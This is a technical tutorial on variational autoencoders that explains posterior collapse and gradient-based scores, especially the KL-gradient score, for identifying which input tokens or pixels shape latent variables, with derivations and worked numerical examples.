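# Input gradients as a way to read what latent variables encode in generative models

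## Latent variables, encoders and gradients

A latent-variable model is a generative model that first draws some unobserved numbers, the latent variables, and then produces a text or an image from them. The latent variables, written z, should capture whatever is general about the result, such as the topic of a document or the pose of a face. These meanings emerge in training, so the variables have no labels. One way to work out what they stand for is to use gradients to measure how strongly each part of an input affects them. The technique combines two lines of work that both date from 2013, the variational autoencoder and the use of gradients to explain image classifiers.

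### One sentence through a text variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A model can easily compute how probable a text x is given z, but finding the values of z that could have produced x requires an integral over every possible z, which nobody can compute when the model contains a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore trained a second network, the encoder, to approximate the answer. The encoder takes x and outputs a distribution over z called the approximate posterior, q(z|x). It is a "posterior" because it describes z after the text is known, whereas the prior, p(z), describes z beforehand. The decoder turns a value of z into a distribution over texts, p(x|z). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder and decoder as two coupled models with separate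 parameters, the encoder being an approximate inverse of the decoder.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, adapted the design to sentences. Given "the soup was cold", the model splits the sentence into tokens, here four words, and looks up an embedding for each, a learned vector that represents the word. The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes one embedding at a time and updates a running state, so the state after "cold" depends on the whole sentence. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained a model of this kind on questions from Yahoo. It compressed each question into a z of 32 numbers, compared with 512 for each embedding and 1,024 for the running state.

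From the final state, h, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for every latent dimension. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, write a common version as

μ = W₁h + b₁  and  σ² = exp(W₂h + b₂),

where the W's and b's are learned weights and the exponential keeps the variance positive. The two vectors define q(z|x), a bell curve in each dimension. A sentence thus occupies a soft region of the latent space, where an ordinary autoencoder would give it a single point. The model next draws a sample, z = μ + σε, with ε taken from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Writing the sample this way confines the randomness to ε. The value of z then varies smoothly with μ and σ, and training can pass error signals from the decoder back to the encoder.

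The decoder is usually another recurrent network. During training, it receives z and the true preceding words, and predicts the next word. For example, given z and "the soup was", it has to give "cold" a high probability.

### The training objective

Training adjusts both networks to maximise one quantity for each text:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The E stands for an average over samples of z from the approximate posterior. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability of the text under the model. Researchers would like to maximise log p(x) but cannot compute it, so they maximise the bound instead.

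The first part is the reconstruction term, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original sentence. It rewards an encoder that tells sentences apart. Bowman and colleagues point out that with this term alone, the variances would shrink towards zero and every sentence would again become an isolated point.

The second part, the KL term, works against that. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the approximate posterior, a measure of how far the encoder's output for this sentence departs from what the model assumed before the sentence arrived. For a Gaussian posterior and a standard Gaussian prior it has an exact formula. Each latent dimension contributes

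½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior, so its KL penalty is zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). The encoder therefore increases the penalty when it marks a sentence as unusual, and training settles where any further increase would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction.

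### Fixed, learned and context-dependent priors

The KL term measures a distance from the prior, so its value depends on the choice of prior. Kingma and Welling used a standard Gaussian with no adjustable parameters, as did Bowman and colleagues. The document model in *Neural Variational Inference for Text Processing* (2015) uses the same prior.

Serban, Ororbia and colleagues (2016), in *Piecewise Latent Variables for Neural Variational Text Processing*, learned the prior's mean and variance during training, with the same values for all documents. On a collection of newsgroup posts, their version reached a test perplexity of 651, against 836 for the best earlier model with a fixed prior. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts words, so lower is better.) They also changed how the posterior is built and trained both networks at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the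 prior alone. In addition, they introduced latent variables with a piecewise constant distribution, a histogram with adjustable bar heights, which can have several peaks where a Gaussian has only one.

For dialogue, the same paper uses a prior that depends on context. The model computes p(z) for each utterance from the conversation so far, and the encoder computes the approximate posterior from the conversation and the utterance itself. The KL term therefore measures how much the new utterance changes the distribution over z that the model had computed from the conversation. An earlier word can affect both distributions, which makes the gradient of the KL term with respect to that word harder to interpret.

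### Posterior collapse

Bowman and colleagues encountered posterior collapse, a failure that has recurred in text models since. In most of their training runs, the encoder ended up producing the prior for every sentence, which made the KL term zero. The decoder had become an ordinary language model whose predictions did not depend on z.

Strong decoders can cause posterior collapse because they can model text without using z. The probability of any sentence is a product of next-word probabilities, each conditional on the words before, and a large enough recurrent network can learn these directly. Encoding information in z then increases the KL penalty without improving reconstruction, so the objective is highest when z carries no information. Training makes this worse because samples of z are mostly noise early on, and the decoder improves faster by relying on the preceding words. Almost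 no error signal then reaches the encoder, so the model remains in this state.

Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the KL term a small weight at first and raised it gradually, and they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, their best model with a normal decoder had a KL term of 2 nats. When the decoder received no preceding words, the KL term rose to 15 nats, but the overall fit was much poorer. The remedies do not always work. Kim and colleagues also raised the KL weight gradually on their Yahoo questions, and the standard model still finished with a KL term of 0.0. The document model of *Neural Variational Inference for Text Processing* avoids the problem because it has a weak decoder, which generates every word independently given z, so anything the words have in common has to come through z.

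Researchers still disagree about the root cause of posterior collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that it is more than an optimisation failure, and that it sets in abruptly when the noise the decoder assumes in the data exceeds the data's variance along its most variable direction. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, describes two causes that reinforce each other. As the posterior widens, the benefit to reconstruction fades faster than the pull of the KL term, and the sampling noise destroys so much of the encoder's signal that losing the rest does little further harm to reconstruction. Demisse also treats collapse as happening dimension by dimension. A standard model lost 16 latent dimensions on a set of handwritten digits, and changing the sampling noise reduced that to one. Partial collapse matters for interpreting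 z because a model with a healthy total KL term may still contain dead dimensions. A dead dimension has the same distribution whatever the input, so its gradient with respect to every word is zero.

### Gradients as explanations of classifiers

The derivative of an output with respect to one input number is a local rate of change. If it is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient collects these derivatives for all the inputs. It describes the effect of very small changes to the current input, so it may not predict the effect of removing a word.

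Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class such as "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A map of the sizes of these derivatives, called a saliency map, takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. Simonyan and colleagues credited Baehrens and co-authors with a similar technique, published in 2010. As an indirect check, they used the maps to locate objects in photographs, having trained the network only on image labels, and came within the accepted error on 53.6% of test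 images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines saliency maps this way and warns that raw maps tend to be noisy.

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) differentiated with respect to the numbers in each word's embedding. They trained three recurrent networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For "I hate the movie", the derivatives were largest for "hate" in all three networks.

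A longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", showed a weakness of the method. The simplest of the networks had large derivatives only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it the second clause alone, it classified that as positive, so its classification of the full sentence must have depended on the words with small derivatives. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not be enough where a network is highly nonlinear. The same caution applies to encoders of latent variables, which are nonlinear networks of the same family.

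### Choosing what to differentiate

A gradient map needs a single number to differentiate. For a classifier this is the class score, but a latent variable has no class. Brocki and Chung (2019) point out this problem in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* and propose a concept score instead. They encode photographs of smiling faces and of other faces, average each group's latent vectors, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in latent space that represents "smile". The concept score is the inner product of this direction with a new photograph's latent vector, and they differentiate it with respect to the pixels. For smiles, the maps highlighted the mouth and chin or the teeth and cheeks, depending on the rule for passing gradients backwards.

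The proposal needs labels again, since someone has to say which faces smile, or at least which examples represent a concept. Other choices need no labels. One is to differentiate each entry of μ separately. Serban and colleagues instead differentiated the KL term and ranked words by the squared norm of the gradient at each embedding, the KL-gradient score. The two methods can rank the same words differently. A word might strongly change one latent dimension but barely change the KL term, for instance if it moves the mean from 1 to −1, where the KL term has the same value.

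The choice of number also depends on what the researcher wants to know, and three questions are easy to run together:

- Which inputs shape z? This concerns the encoder alone, and derivatives of its output with respect to the word embeddings bear on it directly.
- What does z contain? This concerns the information that somebody could recover from z about the text.
- What does the decoder use? This concerns the effect of z on the words that come out.

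A word can influence a latent variable without being recoverable from it. If a latent variable recorded only sentence length, for example, every word would affect it, but nobody could recover a single word from it. Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is at least as large as the mutual information between the text and z, so it limits how much z encodes about the text but doesn't show what z encodes. In *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*, Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) trained models on children's books while holding the KL term at chosen values. At 3 nats, enough to distinguish about 20 equally likely alternatives, 8 of the 64 latent dimensions were active. At 100 nats, all 64 were active and reconstruction was far better.

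Information in z does not necessarily affect the output. Demisse compared two image models with nearly the same overall fit, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, and found a 6.2-fold difference in how much of the decoder's capacity went to z. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) likewise examines effects on output, looking for the internal features of language models that have the most causal influence on the generated text.

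*Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice* (2020) includes a case where the encoder and decoder link the same latent variable to different word positions. The encoder uses attention, which gives each latent variable a set of weights over the input tokens. One variable put nearly all its weight on positions 5 and 6, almost regardless of which words were there. Yet in one of the paper's examples of generated text, the same variable influenced the word at position 9. Attention weights are not gradients, but a list of the most influential input words would likewise include the fifth and sixth words and miss the ninth.

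## How the KL-gradient score is computed

The KL term is a single number for a whole text. Differentiating it with respect to each token's embedding gives one vector per token, and the length of that vector is the token's score. The calculation uses only the encoder and the prior, so the decoder doesn't need to run.

### The procedure

Serban and colleagues describe the method in two appendices, one on newsgroup posts and one on Twitter conversations. It requires a trained model and a set of test texts.

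1. Look up the embedding of every token in a text and run the encoder, which outputs the parameters of the approximate posterior. For a Gaussian these are μ and σ in each latent dimension.
2. Insert them into the formula for the KL term. The formula is exact, so there is no need to sample z.
3. Backpropagate from the KL term to the embeddings. Each token t receives a vector of derivatives, g_t = ∂KL/∂e_t, with as many entries as its embedding e_t.
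4. Square the entries of g_t and add them up. The result, ‖g_t‖², is the token's KL-gradient score.
5. Rank the tokens of the text by score and note the top five.
6. Repeat for every test text, and count how often each word is in the top five.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. In training, an optimiser uses the resulting derivatives to change the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and we need the derivatives with respect to the embeddings. A single backward pass gives g_t for all the tokens.

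The Twitter test set had 9,399 conversations, averaging about six utterances and 94 words. For each conversation, Serban and colleagues computed the prior from every utterance but the last and the posterior from all of them, then differentiated the KL divergence between the two with respect to every word in the conversation. Each ranking has five places per conversation, or about 47,000 places. The counts are not adjusted for word frequency, so a common word has more chances to be counted than a rare one. The model used a vocabulary of 5,000 sub-words, so a rare word could be split into several tokens, each with its own gradient.

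The score needs more care when the encoder ignores word order. In the equations of Serban and colleagues' document model, the first layer adds up the embeddings of all the words, each multiplied by its count in the document. The derivative with respect to a word's embedding is then that count times a vector that is the same for every word. Ranking words by the squared norm of this derivative would put the document's most frequent words first, in the same order for every group of latent variables. The published results differ between groups, so the calculation must have distinguished the words in some other way. One option is to differentiate with respect to the word's count, which gives the inner product of the shared vector and the word's embedding.

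The method also works on images. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019) use it to map suspicious regions in brain scans. Reconstruction error has a value at every pixel, but the KL term has only one value per image, so they differentiate it with respect to the pixels to get a map, which they call KL-grad. A greyscale pixel is a single number, so the norm of its gradient is the absolute value of the derivative. They also combine KL-grad with the reconstruction error by multiplying them at each pixel, because their sizes differ by several orders of magnitude.

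### The gradient for a Gaussian posterior

With a standard Gaussian prior, latent dimension j contributes ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1) to the KL term. The derivative of this with respect to μ_j is μ_j. The derivative with respect to σ_j is σ_j − 1/σ_j, where the second part comes from the logarithm. By the chain rule, the gradient at token t is

g_t = Σ_j [ μ_j ∇μ_j + (σ_j − 1/σ_j) ∇σ_j ].

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the token's embedding, so ∇μ_j is a vector that describes how the mean of dimension j responds to small changes in that embedding. The terms in ∇μ_j form the mean part of the sum, and the terms in ∇σ_j form the variance part.

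The factors μ_j and σ_j − 1/σ_j weight the latent dimensions and are the same for every token in a text, so token scores differ only because tokens affect μ and σ differently. When a dimension has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the factors are 1 and −1.5, so a small change in σ affects the KL term more than an equal change in μ. When μ = 0 and σ = 1, both factors are zero, and the dimension adds nothing to any token's score, however strongly the token affects μ and σ.

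In the common encoder with μ = W₁h + b₁ and σ² = exp(W₂h + b₂), the derivative with respect to the final state h is

W₁ᵀμ + ½W₂ᵀ(σ² − 1).

The rest of the backward pass starts from this vector, and the recurrent network determines how much of it reaches each token.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two latent dimensions and two-dimensional embeddings, and its encoder outputs μ = (2, 0) and σ = (1, 1) for some text. The KL term is ½ × 2² = 2 nats, all from the first dimension. Suppose also that σ does not depend on the tokens, and that two tokens in the text, A and C, affect μ₁ but not μ₂.

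| | Token A | Token C |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the mean, ∇μ₁ | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0) |
| Gradient of the KL term, 2∇μ₁ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0) |
| KL-gradient score | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0 | 0.04 |

The norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the KL term can rise as the embedding moves, so we can check the norms by taking a small step. If A's embedding moves by 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), μ₁ rises from 2 to about 2.005 and the KL term from 2 to about 2.010 nats. If C's embedding moves by 0.01 in its own steepest direction, μ₁ rises to about 2.001 and the KL term to about 2.002 nats. The KL term rises five times as much for A as for C, which matches their gradient norms of 1.0 and 0.2.

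The scores differ by a factor of 25 because they are squared norms. Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the norm and the squared norm produce the same ranking. But squaring exaggerates the gaps, which matters when averaging scores over texts or reading them as proportions.

### From a vector to a score

Some other ways of turning a token's gradient into one number change the ranking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of how well such scores expose planted shortcuts in text classifiers, lists three in use: the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length; the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values; and the mean of the entries. The L1 and L2 norms usually give the same ranking, but a token with gradient (1, 0) ranks above one with gradient (0.6, 0.6) by the L2 norm (1 versus about 0.85) and below it by the L1 norm (1 versus 1.2). In some experiments on the Twitter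 model, Serban and colleagues found similar patterns with both norms. The mean is riskier because positive and negative entries cancel, so a gradient of (0.6, −0.6) has a mean of zero.

The L2 norm of the gradient is still used for classifiers. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) differentiates the predicted class's score and uses the norm of that gradient as part of a defence against hidden triggers in language models. The KL-gradient score differentiates the KL term instead and squares the norm.

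Norms also discard the sign, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, so a token that would raise the KL term can have the same score as one that would lower it. The usual signed alternative, gradient times input, is the inner product of a token's gradient with its embedding. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that the norm measures how sensitive the output is to a change at that position, whereas gradient times input estimates the effect of the word actually there.

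Gradient times input and the KL-gradient score can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose that token A has the embedding (1, −1) and token C has (3, 0). Gradient times input is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for A and 0.6 for C, so C ranks higher, although A's KL-gradient score is 25 times as large as C's. A ranks lower on gradient times input because its embedding lies in a direction to which the encoder responds weakly.

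### Learned priors and separate KL terms

The formula above assumes a standard Gaussian prior, but Serban and colleagues learned theirs. For a prior with mean m and standard deviation τ in some dimension, that dimension's contribution to the gradient becomes

((μ − m)/τ²) ∇μ + (σ/τ² − 1/σ) ∇σ.

The mean now counts by its distance from the learned prior mean. The formula suffices for the document model, whose prior is the same for every document. In the dialogue model, words from earlier utterances also move the prior, which adds two terms:

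−((μ − m)/τ²) ∇m + (1/τ − (σ² + (μ − m)²)/τ³) ∇τ.

If an earlier word moves the posterior and prior means in the same way and leaves the variances unchanged, the contributions cancel and its score is zero.

Serban and colleagues also gave each Gaussian dimension two learned gates, one for the mean and one for the variance. The posterior mean is (1 − α)m + αμ̂, where α is the gate, m is the prior mean and μ̂ is a new estimate from the text. The variance is computed the same way with its own gate. Both gates start at zero, which makes the posterior equal to the prior. If a dimension's gates stay at zero, that dimension adds nothing to any token's gradient.

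Their piecewise latent variables need a different formula. Each one lies between 0 and 1, and its distribution is a histogram with n bars of equal width. If the posterior assigns probability p_i to bar i and the prior assigns r_i, the KL term is Σ p_i log(p_i/r_i). With three bars, an even prior and posterior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this comes to about 0.46 nats. The encoder sets each bar's height to the exponential of a number ℓ_i, so differentiating gives

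g_t = Σ_i p_i [log(p_i/r_i) − KL] ∇ℓ_i

for a prior that the token does not affect. A token scores highly if it shifts probability towards or away from bars that the posterior already treats very differently from the prior.

In models with both kinds of latent variable, the total KL term is the sum of a Gaussian part and a piecewise part. Serban and colleagues differentiated each part separately and ranked the tokens in each text twice, once by their effect on the Gaussian divergence and once by their effect on the piecewise divergence. The same method works for any group of latent variables that has its own term in the KL sum, even a single dimension.

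The scores for the Gaussian and piecewise parts do not add up to the score for the total KL term, because the gradients are added as vectors before squaring. If a token has the gradient (1, 0) for the Gaussian part and (−1, 0) for the piecewise part, it scores 1 on each part but 0 on the total. Multiplying the whole KL term by a constant does not change the ranking of tokens, because it scales every score equally. Serban and colleagues trained some dialogue models with a final KL weight of 0.25, and including that weight would divide every score by 16.

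### Differentiating the norm of z

The KL term is not the only label-free scalar available. Kim and colleagues differentiate the length of z instead, ‖z‖ = √(Σ_j z_j²). Their measure, input saliency, is

‖ E[ ∂‖z‖/∂e_t ] ‖,

where the average is over samples of z from the approximate posterior. To compute it, one draws z = μ + σε, differentiates ‖z‖ with ε constant, averages the gradient vectors over several draws, and takes the norm of the average. Because the norm comes last, gradients that point in opposite directions in different samples cancel. The KL-gradient score involves no such sampling.

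Kim and colleagues call the norm of z "a rather crude measure" because it measures only movement towards or away from the origin, not movement around it. They would have preferred to analyse the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every latent dimension with respect to every embedding coordinate, and especially its spectrum, which describes how strongly the encoder stretches small changes in each direction. They judged that this would take too much computation to do for every token in the corpus. Their z has 32 dimensions, and ordinary backpropagation would need a separate pass for each.

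*Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations* (2020) takes the magnitude of each latent dimension's derivative with respect to a token's embedding and sums these magnitudes over the dimensions, without using the derivatives' spectrum. This weights every dimension equally, whatever its current value, but the KL term gives a dimension with a mean of 2 twice the weight of one with a mean of 1.

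### Label-free importance

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) start with classifiers for which several classes are plausible. They compute an importance score for each class and weight it by that class's probability, instead of explaining only the most probable class. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the attribution for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For these methods, the combined score can be computed in one calculation on the weighted sum of the class outputs.

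They then replace the class probabilities with the entries of a representation vector f(x), such as the encoder's output. For an original input x and a variable input x̃, the scalar is the inner product

g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩.

The first vector stays constant. Label-free importance applies an attribution method to this function at x̃ = x, so each entry of the representation is weighted by its own current value. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify this weighting on the grounds that common neurons are inactive when their values are near zero. That reasoning transfers poorly to the mean of a Gaussian latent variable, where zero is an ordinary value in the middle of the range.

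Many attribution methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the function's output minus a constant baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the label-free version inherits it. Since g_x(x) is the inner product of f(x) with itself, the scores satisfy

Σ_i b_i = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀,

where b_i is the score of input coordinate i and b₀ is the baseline. One complete method is integrated gradients. It moves the input in a straight line from a reference input x̄ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each coordinate's average by the distance that the coordinate travelled. Its baseline is g_x(x̄). If μ is (2, 0) for the text and (0.5, 0) for the reference, for example, the scores must add up to 4 − 1 = 3.

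The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the KL-gradient scores of a text do not divide up its KL term. In the worked example, A's score of 1.0 does not mean that A accounts for 1 of the 2 nats. A complete score must depend on the input's value as well as the gradient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a general version of this for sufficiently smooth models, showing that any method that satisfies completeness and two other standard requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder.

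Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that rotating the axes of the latent space leaves label-free importance unchanged. This is desirable because nobody assigned a meaning to the axes. The KL term has the same property under a standard Gaussian prior, because rotation doesn't change that prior. Summing the magnitudes for each latent dimension separately gives a score that can change under rotation. For example, if a token moves one latent dimension at a rate of 1 and another at 0, the sum is 1, but after a 45-degree rotation both rates are about 0.71 and the sum is about 1.41.

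### When the three scores agree

The KL-gradient score, label-free importance and input saliency come from different papers and differentiate different scalars, but they are close relatives. The argument below is a derivation from their definitions, not a result from any of the papers. It assumes a standard Gaussian prior and a posterior that comes straight from the encoder. (Kim and colleagues' best model refines the encoder's output with 20 optimisation steps per text, which complicates the derivatives.)

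Take the encoder mean as the representation, so that f(x) = μ(x). Crabbé and van der Schaar do this when they map the individual latent dimensions of variational autoencoders. With the first vector constant, the gradient of the inner product at the original input is

Σ_j μ_j ∇μ_j.

This equals the mean part of the KL gradient, because the means enter the KL term as ½‖μ‖², whose gradient is the same vector. If both vectors in the inner product varied, the gradient would double, but the ranking would not change. The squared norm over each token's embedding is 1.0 for A and 0.04 for C, which matches their KL-gradient scores because σ does not change with either token. For a learned prior that is the same for all texts, the equivalence holds if the representation is (μ − m)/τ.

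Input saliency requires one more step. The gradient of the length of z is

(1/‖z‖) Σ_j z_j (∇μ_j + ε_j ∇σ_j).

When the posterior variance is negligible and stays so under small changes to the embeddings, z is almost equal to μ and the terms in ∇σ_j drop out. Input saliency then reduces to the mean part of the KL gradient divided by ‖μ‖. The divisor is the same for every token in a text, so input saliency ranks the tokens in the same order as label-free importance. Input saliency is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for C.

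The divisor affects comparisons between texts. If another text has μ = (4, 0) and a token with the same ∇μ₁ as A, the norm of that token's KL gradient is 2 instead of 1, but its input saliency is still 0.5. The divisor can therefore change averages over a corpus, but not top-five counts, which depend only on how tokens rank within each text.

The variance part of the KL gradient can still matter when the variance itself is negligible. It equals (σ² − 1) times the gradient of log σ, so for small σ it depends on the proportional change in σ. If a shift in a token's embedding doubles σ from 0.01 to 0.02, z barely changes, but the KL term falls by about 0.69 nats. Such a token can rank high on the KL-gradient score and low on the other two.

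All three rankings coincide exactly when σ is the same in every dimension and does not depend on the tokens. The variance part of the KL gradient is then zero, and by symmetry the average of z/‖z‖ points in the direction of μ, however large σ is. In the worked example, which meets this condition, the input saliencies of A and C are about 0.42 and 0.08 when σ = 1. Both are lower than in the zero-variance limit, but their ratio is still five to one. If σ differs between dimensions, averaging over samples reduces the relative weight of the noisier dimensions, so input saliency can order the tokens differently.

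## What the score measures and what it assumes

Serban and colleagues write that the higher a word's score (its squared gradient norm), "the more influence it will have on the posterior approximation". The definitions alone show that this doesn't always hold. With a fixed prior, a word with a high score must move the posterior, but a word with a score of zero may move it further than any other word in the text. If the prior depends on context, even a word with a high score may not move the posterior at all.

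### Distance from the prior and movement of the posterior

The KL term measures how far the posterior is from the prior. A word can move the posterior without changing this distance.

In the worked example, the encoder outputs μ = (2, 0) and σ = (1, 1), and tokens A and C affect only μ₁. Suppose a third token, B, affects only μ₂, with ∇μ₂ = (3, 0). The gradient of the KL term at B is μ₂∇μ₂ = 0 × (3, 0), so B's KL-gradient score is 0. But a small change to B's embedding can move the posterior six times as far as an equal change to A's, because (3, 0) is six times as long as (0.3, 0.4).

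To measure influence on the posterior, one has to compare the posterior before and after the change. The KL divergence between the two, KL(q_old ‖ q_new), is the posterior shift. If a latent dimension's mean changes by a and its standard deviation by b, that dimension contributes exactly

log((σ + b)/σ) + (σ² + a²)/(2(σ + b)²) − ½.

For small a and b, this is approximately ½(a² + 2b²)/σ². The terms proportional to b must cancel because the divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing changes, so its slope at that point is zero. Backpropagating from the posterior shift at the original text would therefore give every token a gradient of zero, and the lowest-order nonzero approximation is the second-order one.

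The weights 1/σ² and 2/σ² are the Fisher information of a Gaussian, which measures how sharply a distribution changes with its parameters. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) uses the general rule that the KL divergence between a distribution and a slightly altered copy is half the squared change in the parameters, weighted by the Fisher information. It applies this rule to decoders, using the Jacobian to convert small changes in z into changes in the output distribution. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) gives the Gaussian case with the same two weights.

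The same algebra works for an encoder, with token embeddings in place of z. If a token's embedding moves by a small vector δ, the mean of dimension j changes by ∇μ_j·δ and its standard deviation by ∇σ_j·δ. The posterior shift is then about

½ Σ_j [(∇μ_j·δ)² + 2(∇σ_j·δ)²]/σ_j².

This still depends on the direction of δ. Adding up the squared lengths of the derivative vectors removes the direction and gives a posterior-shift score for token t:

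S_t = Σ_j (‖∇μ_j‖² + 2‖∇σ_j‖²)/σ_j².

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the means | ∇μ₁ = (0.3, 0.4) | ∇μ₂ = (3, 0) | ∇μ₁ = (0.1, 0) |
| KL-gradient score | 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Posterior-shift score | 0.25 | 9 | 0.01 |

Work on adversarial attacks uses quantities close to S_t. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for small changes to an image that move the posterior as far as possible. They used the encoder's Jacobian to approximate the change in the mean, and measured the attack's effect with a KL divergence averaged over its two directions. For small changes the two directions give the same value, so the averaging does not affect S_t. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, also included the derivatives of σ. They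 showed that the best attack follows the direction that the encoder stretches most. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, steps in this direction left the picture looking the same but greatly changed its reconstruction, so moving the posterior can strongly affect the decoder's output.

Khan and Storkey do not divide by σ², but a change of 0.1 in a mean shifts the posterior by 0.005 nats when σ = 1 and by 0.5 nats when σ = 0.1. Experiments in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) support dividing. Adding a constant to the encoder's σ made the models more robust to attack, and larger constants increased the robustness further.

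S_t takes a lot of computation, which also kept Kim and colleagues from analysing the Jacobian. Their encoder outputs 64 numbers (32 means and 32 variances), each of which needs its own backward pass. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* saves time on decoders by nudging one latent coordinate at a time, but doing the same for this encoder would mean nudging each of 512 embedding coordinates for every token. Random weighting needs fewer backward passes. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers by a random sign and by the square root of its Fisher information (held constant), then adds up the results and backpropagates from the sum. The gradient's squared norm at each token equals S_t on average, because the cross terms have random signs and cancel, so a handful of passes gives an estimate.

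### What a high score guarantees

The KL gradient combines the same derivative vectors as S_t, but with weights that depend on where the posterior is. Writing it that way and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for a standard Gaussian prior,

‖g_t‖² ≤ W × S_t,  where W = Σ_j [σ_j²μ_j² + ½(σ_j² − 1)²].

W is the same for every token in a text. In the worked example it is 4, so a token's KL-gradient score can be at most four times its posterior-shift score. A and C are at this limit (1.0 = 4 × 0.25 and 0.04 = 4 × 0.01). B scores 0, although its limit is 36.

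The inequality sets a lower bound on how far a token moves the posterior, but no upper bound. Any token in this text with a KL-gradient score of 1.0 must have a posterior-shift score of at least 0.25, but a token with a low KL-gradient score could still move the posterior a lot. A list of the five words with the highest KL-gradient scores may therefore leave out the most influential word in the text.

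Many such omissions are possible. When σ = 1 in every dimension, the only independent direction in which moving the mean changes the KL term to first order is directly towards or away from the origin. In a 32-dimensional latent space, the mean can move in the other 31 directions without changing the term to first order. Serban and colleagues' dialogue models had 100 Gaussian variables per utterance, so they had 99 such directions.

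Piecewise latent variables have the same gap. Take the earlier example with three bars, an even prior, and posterior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A token that moves probability from the second bar to the third leaves the KL term unchanged to first order, because both bars have the same height. Its KL-gradient score is 0. The posterior has still moved, and by an amount that the Fisher information for a histogram captures: the token's posterior-shift score is

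Σ_i p_i ‖∇ℓ_i − Σ_k p_k ∇ℓ_k‖²,

where ℓ_i is the logarithm of the height of bar i, as before. If the token has ∇ℓ₃ = (1, 0) and ∇ℓ₂ = (−1, 0), this comes to 0.2.

The KL-gradient score identifies exactly which tokens most affect how unusual the posterior is relative to the prior. This is narrower than identifying what the latent variable encodes, but it is the right measure for some purposes. When Zimmerer and colleagues search brain scans for suspicious regions, they want to find pixels that push the scan away from what is normal under the model. A pixel like B is irrelevant to that search because it only exchanges one ordinary encoding for another.

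### Scores near posterior collapse

If σ = 1 in every dimension, W equals ‖μ‖², which is twice the KL term. The same holds approximately for any posterior close to the prior, so in both cases

KL-gradient score ≤ 2 × KL term × posterior-shift score.

Every token's KL-gradient score approaches zero as the KL term does, even if the tokens still move the posterior. Suppose the encoder had output μ = (0.2, 0) for the text in the worked example, with the same derivatives. The KL term would be 0.02 nats instead of 2, and A's KL-gradient score would fall from 1.0 to 0.01, but its posterior-shift score would still be 0.25. KL-gradient scores are therefore hard to compare between texts with different KL terms.

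Under full posterior collapse, the posterior-shift scores are also zero, which is correct because no word has any influence. The ranking can still mislead, because a program that lists the five highest-scoring words will list five for a collapsed model too, in an order that reflects rounding errors.

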